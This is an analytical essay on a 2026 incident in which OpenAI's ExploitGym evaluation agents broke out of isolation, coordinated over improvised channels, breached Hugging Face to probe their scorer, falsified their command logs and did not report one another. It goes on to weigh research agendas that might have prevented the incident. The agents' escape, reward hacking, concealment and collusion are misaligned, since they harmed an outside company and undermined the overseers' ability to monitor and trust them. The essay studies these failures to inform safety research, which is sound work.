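In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had also tried to cut the agents off from the internet, but without anyone asking them to, they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

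METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

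Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the specified weakness, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

An early report in Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have thought of the attack on Hugging Face as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The employee may still have been right that the agents did not want to cause damage. One agent decided not to reboot or delete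 Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen access. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. The agents had evidently learned some limits but seldom applied them to the break-in.

#### Which failures occurred

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI traces part of the problem to rewards. One agent in training had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the training program rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident. This is a case of a wrongly specified goal, because the reward depended on the result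 and not on how the agent obtained it.

The messages between agents look more like wrong generalization. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and believes the habit spread to improvised channels. But training then also rewarded some of that improvised cooperation, so the two kinds of goal failure are hard to tell apart even with the training records.

Agents also concealed some of their actions, mostly from machines. They falsified the record of some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, though METR saw only small tests of the method. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks and only rarely about deceiving people. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered reporting another agent to a human, but none did so.

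The evidence about motives is imprecise. METR had an AI system label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the system labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. Agents could have several motives, and METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully. METR also did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, so that part of the account comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

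### What research could have done about it

Research on reliability under changed conditions had the best chance of predicting the incident. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents also joined the board more often when they had longer to work. A researcher who had deliberately given agents impossible tasks and plenty of time might have seen the same pattern on a smaller scale.

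However, she would have had to watch what the agents did, not only count their successes, because an honest agent that gives up and a dishonest one whose cheating fails both score zero. The supply office could run a similar test by requesting a part that no supplier makes. A good agent would report that the part doesn't exist, while a bad one might order something else and change its description.

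Studying models' internal workings might have given an earlier warning, for example by tracking during training how strongly a model represented its grader. Anthropic's lens detected the word "reward" in its model with a planted objective, but nobody has shown that the method would work on OpenAI's research model, which METR could not even query.

Detection did not require such advanced methods, because the agents wrote down what they were doing. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check this claim, but its findings make it plausible. Agents that falsified records of their commands did not seem to falsify their reasoning, so anyone who watched only the commands could have missed things that were clear from the reasoning. Research on explanations could help by testing when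 such reasoning is faithful and by condensing thousands of transcripts into something staff can act on.

More warnings might not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach, and no definition of interpretability would have improved OpenAI's decisions about the warnings it had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In late June an alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI found a more serious intrusion on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing two days later.

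Stronger isolation would have prevented the attack most directly. Isolation is security work, but it differs from most of what DARPA's GARD programme funded, because the attackers were the models under test and their targets included the test's own scorer. A certified image classifier would have made no difference. Ren and colleagues list an argument for adversarial robustness that fits this case well: an agent may find and exploit weaknesses in a neural network that guides or grades it, so that network has to withstand such attempts.

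Better resistance to jailbreaks would also have made little difference, since no user was trying to get past a refusal. OpenAI says its normal filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. But OpenAI could not have run the test with those filters on, because they would have flagged the hacking it wanted to measure along with the hacking it didn't.

OpenAI also found that its standard instructions and software for released products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. This supports the objection that circumstances matter as well as learned aims. But the result is preliminary and comes from the company itself. A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the login details that made the attack possible.

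Several of the most useful remedies, such as confining agents and stopping them quickly, fall outside all five meanings, though AI Forge covers them under "control". The claim that official funding leaves alignment failures untouched is therefore too strong for governments that fund such work, but more accurate for a programme that funds only explanations, steady performance or resistance to attacks by outsiders.

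### Other ways to set priorities

Some researchers avoid the ambiguity of the two words by categorizing research differently. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, divides safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening once systems are in use. It further divides development into deciding what a system should do, building it accordingly and verifying the result. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include staff from government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea.

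This division puts a wrongly specified goal and a wrongly generalized one at different stages of development, and it requires researchers to consider where each project's results would be useful. Work on a model's internals, for example, could help verify the model before release or monitor it afterwards. However, the participants aimed to record broad agreement and included topics that many different people suggested, so their list is less useful to a government that can afford only two topics and has to choose.

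Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put resilience first. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because harm depends on how people use it. A model drafting a polite email, for example, has no information about whether the email is part of a fraud. They prefer defences outside the model, which in the supply office would include spending limits, a second signature for ammunition and a stock count at the warehouse. These measures work against all four failures, so the office can adopt them without first identifying which one it has.

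Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that, before release, companies will deal with agents that exploit badly specified goals, because such agents are useless to customers. The incident partly supports this view, since OpenAI never meant to release the model involved and responded with ordinary security measures such as limiting each program's access. But it also shows that a company can accidentally reward such behaviour for months, and that the damage can reach outsiders before any customer has used the model.

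Others would have governments fund security first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead over rival countries would give developers time to work on safety, but that they would lose this time if a rival stole their models. Governments also know more about guarding secrets than about training neural networks, and they can test security measures more easily than an agent's aims. These are good reasons to fund security early but weak reasons to fund nothing else, because an office could protect a model from foreign spies and still use it to draft unnecessary orders.

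There is some basis for the hope, expressed on LessWrong, that AI Forge will bring alignment research into government, because its researchers can work with agencies that will rely on AI agents. However, a year-long project is better suited to testing an existing monitor than to studying how goals form in training. Military buyers may also be satisfied with an agent that obeys its operator, which would leave others to address misuse by the operator.

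The table rates how directly research under each meaning addresses the four failures. The ratings are judgements about what the methods can do if researchers do the work well.

| Meaning | Wrongly specified goal | Wrongly generalized goal | Concealment | Misuse by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanations for users** | Some: faithful reasons can show that an agent is chasing signatures | Little: the same reason may fit both the right aim and the wrong one | Some: OpenAI's agents described their tampering openly, but others may not | Little: the person misusing the system is often the one who gets the explanation |
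| **Knowledge of internal workings** | Some: it may show that a model is tracking its grader | Potentially strong: it could separate two aims that look alike, but nobody can yet do this reliably | Potentially strong: internal signs should be harder to fake than text, though finding none proves little | Some: probes can flag harmful requests |
| **Reliability when conditions change** | Some: new cases expose the fault if testers measure real needs and not the faulty reward | Strong for aims that testers think to separate, as when researchers moved the coin | Little: an agent that recognises a test can behave well throughout | Little: a clerk's dishonest request may look completely ordinary |
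| **Resistance to deliberate attack** | Some: a stronger grader is harder for an agent to exploit | Little: no attacker planted the aim, though searches for backdoors may carry over | Some: tamper-proof records limit what an agent can hide | Some: it stops outsiders who hijack the agent, but not an authorised clerk |
| **Resistance to jailbreaks** | Little: an agent can refuse every forbidden order and still chase signatures | Some: disguised requests show whether a refusal learned in training carries over | Little: counting refusals doesn't show what an agent hides | Strong: this is the purpose of the research, although no defence is complete |
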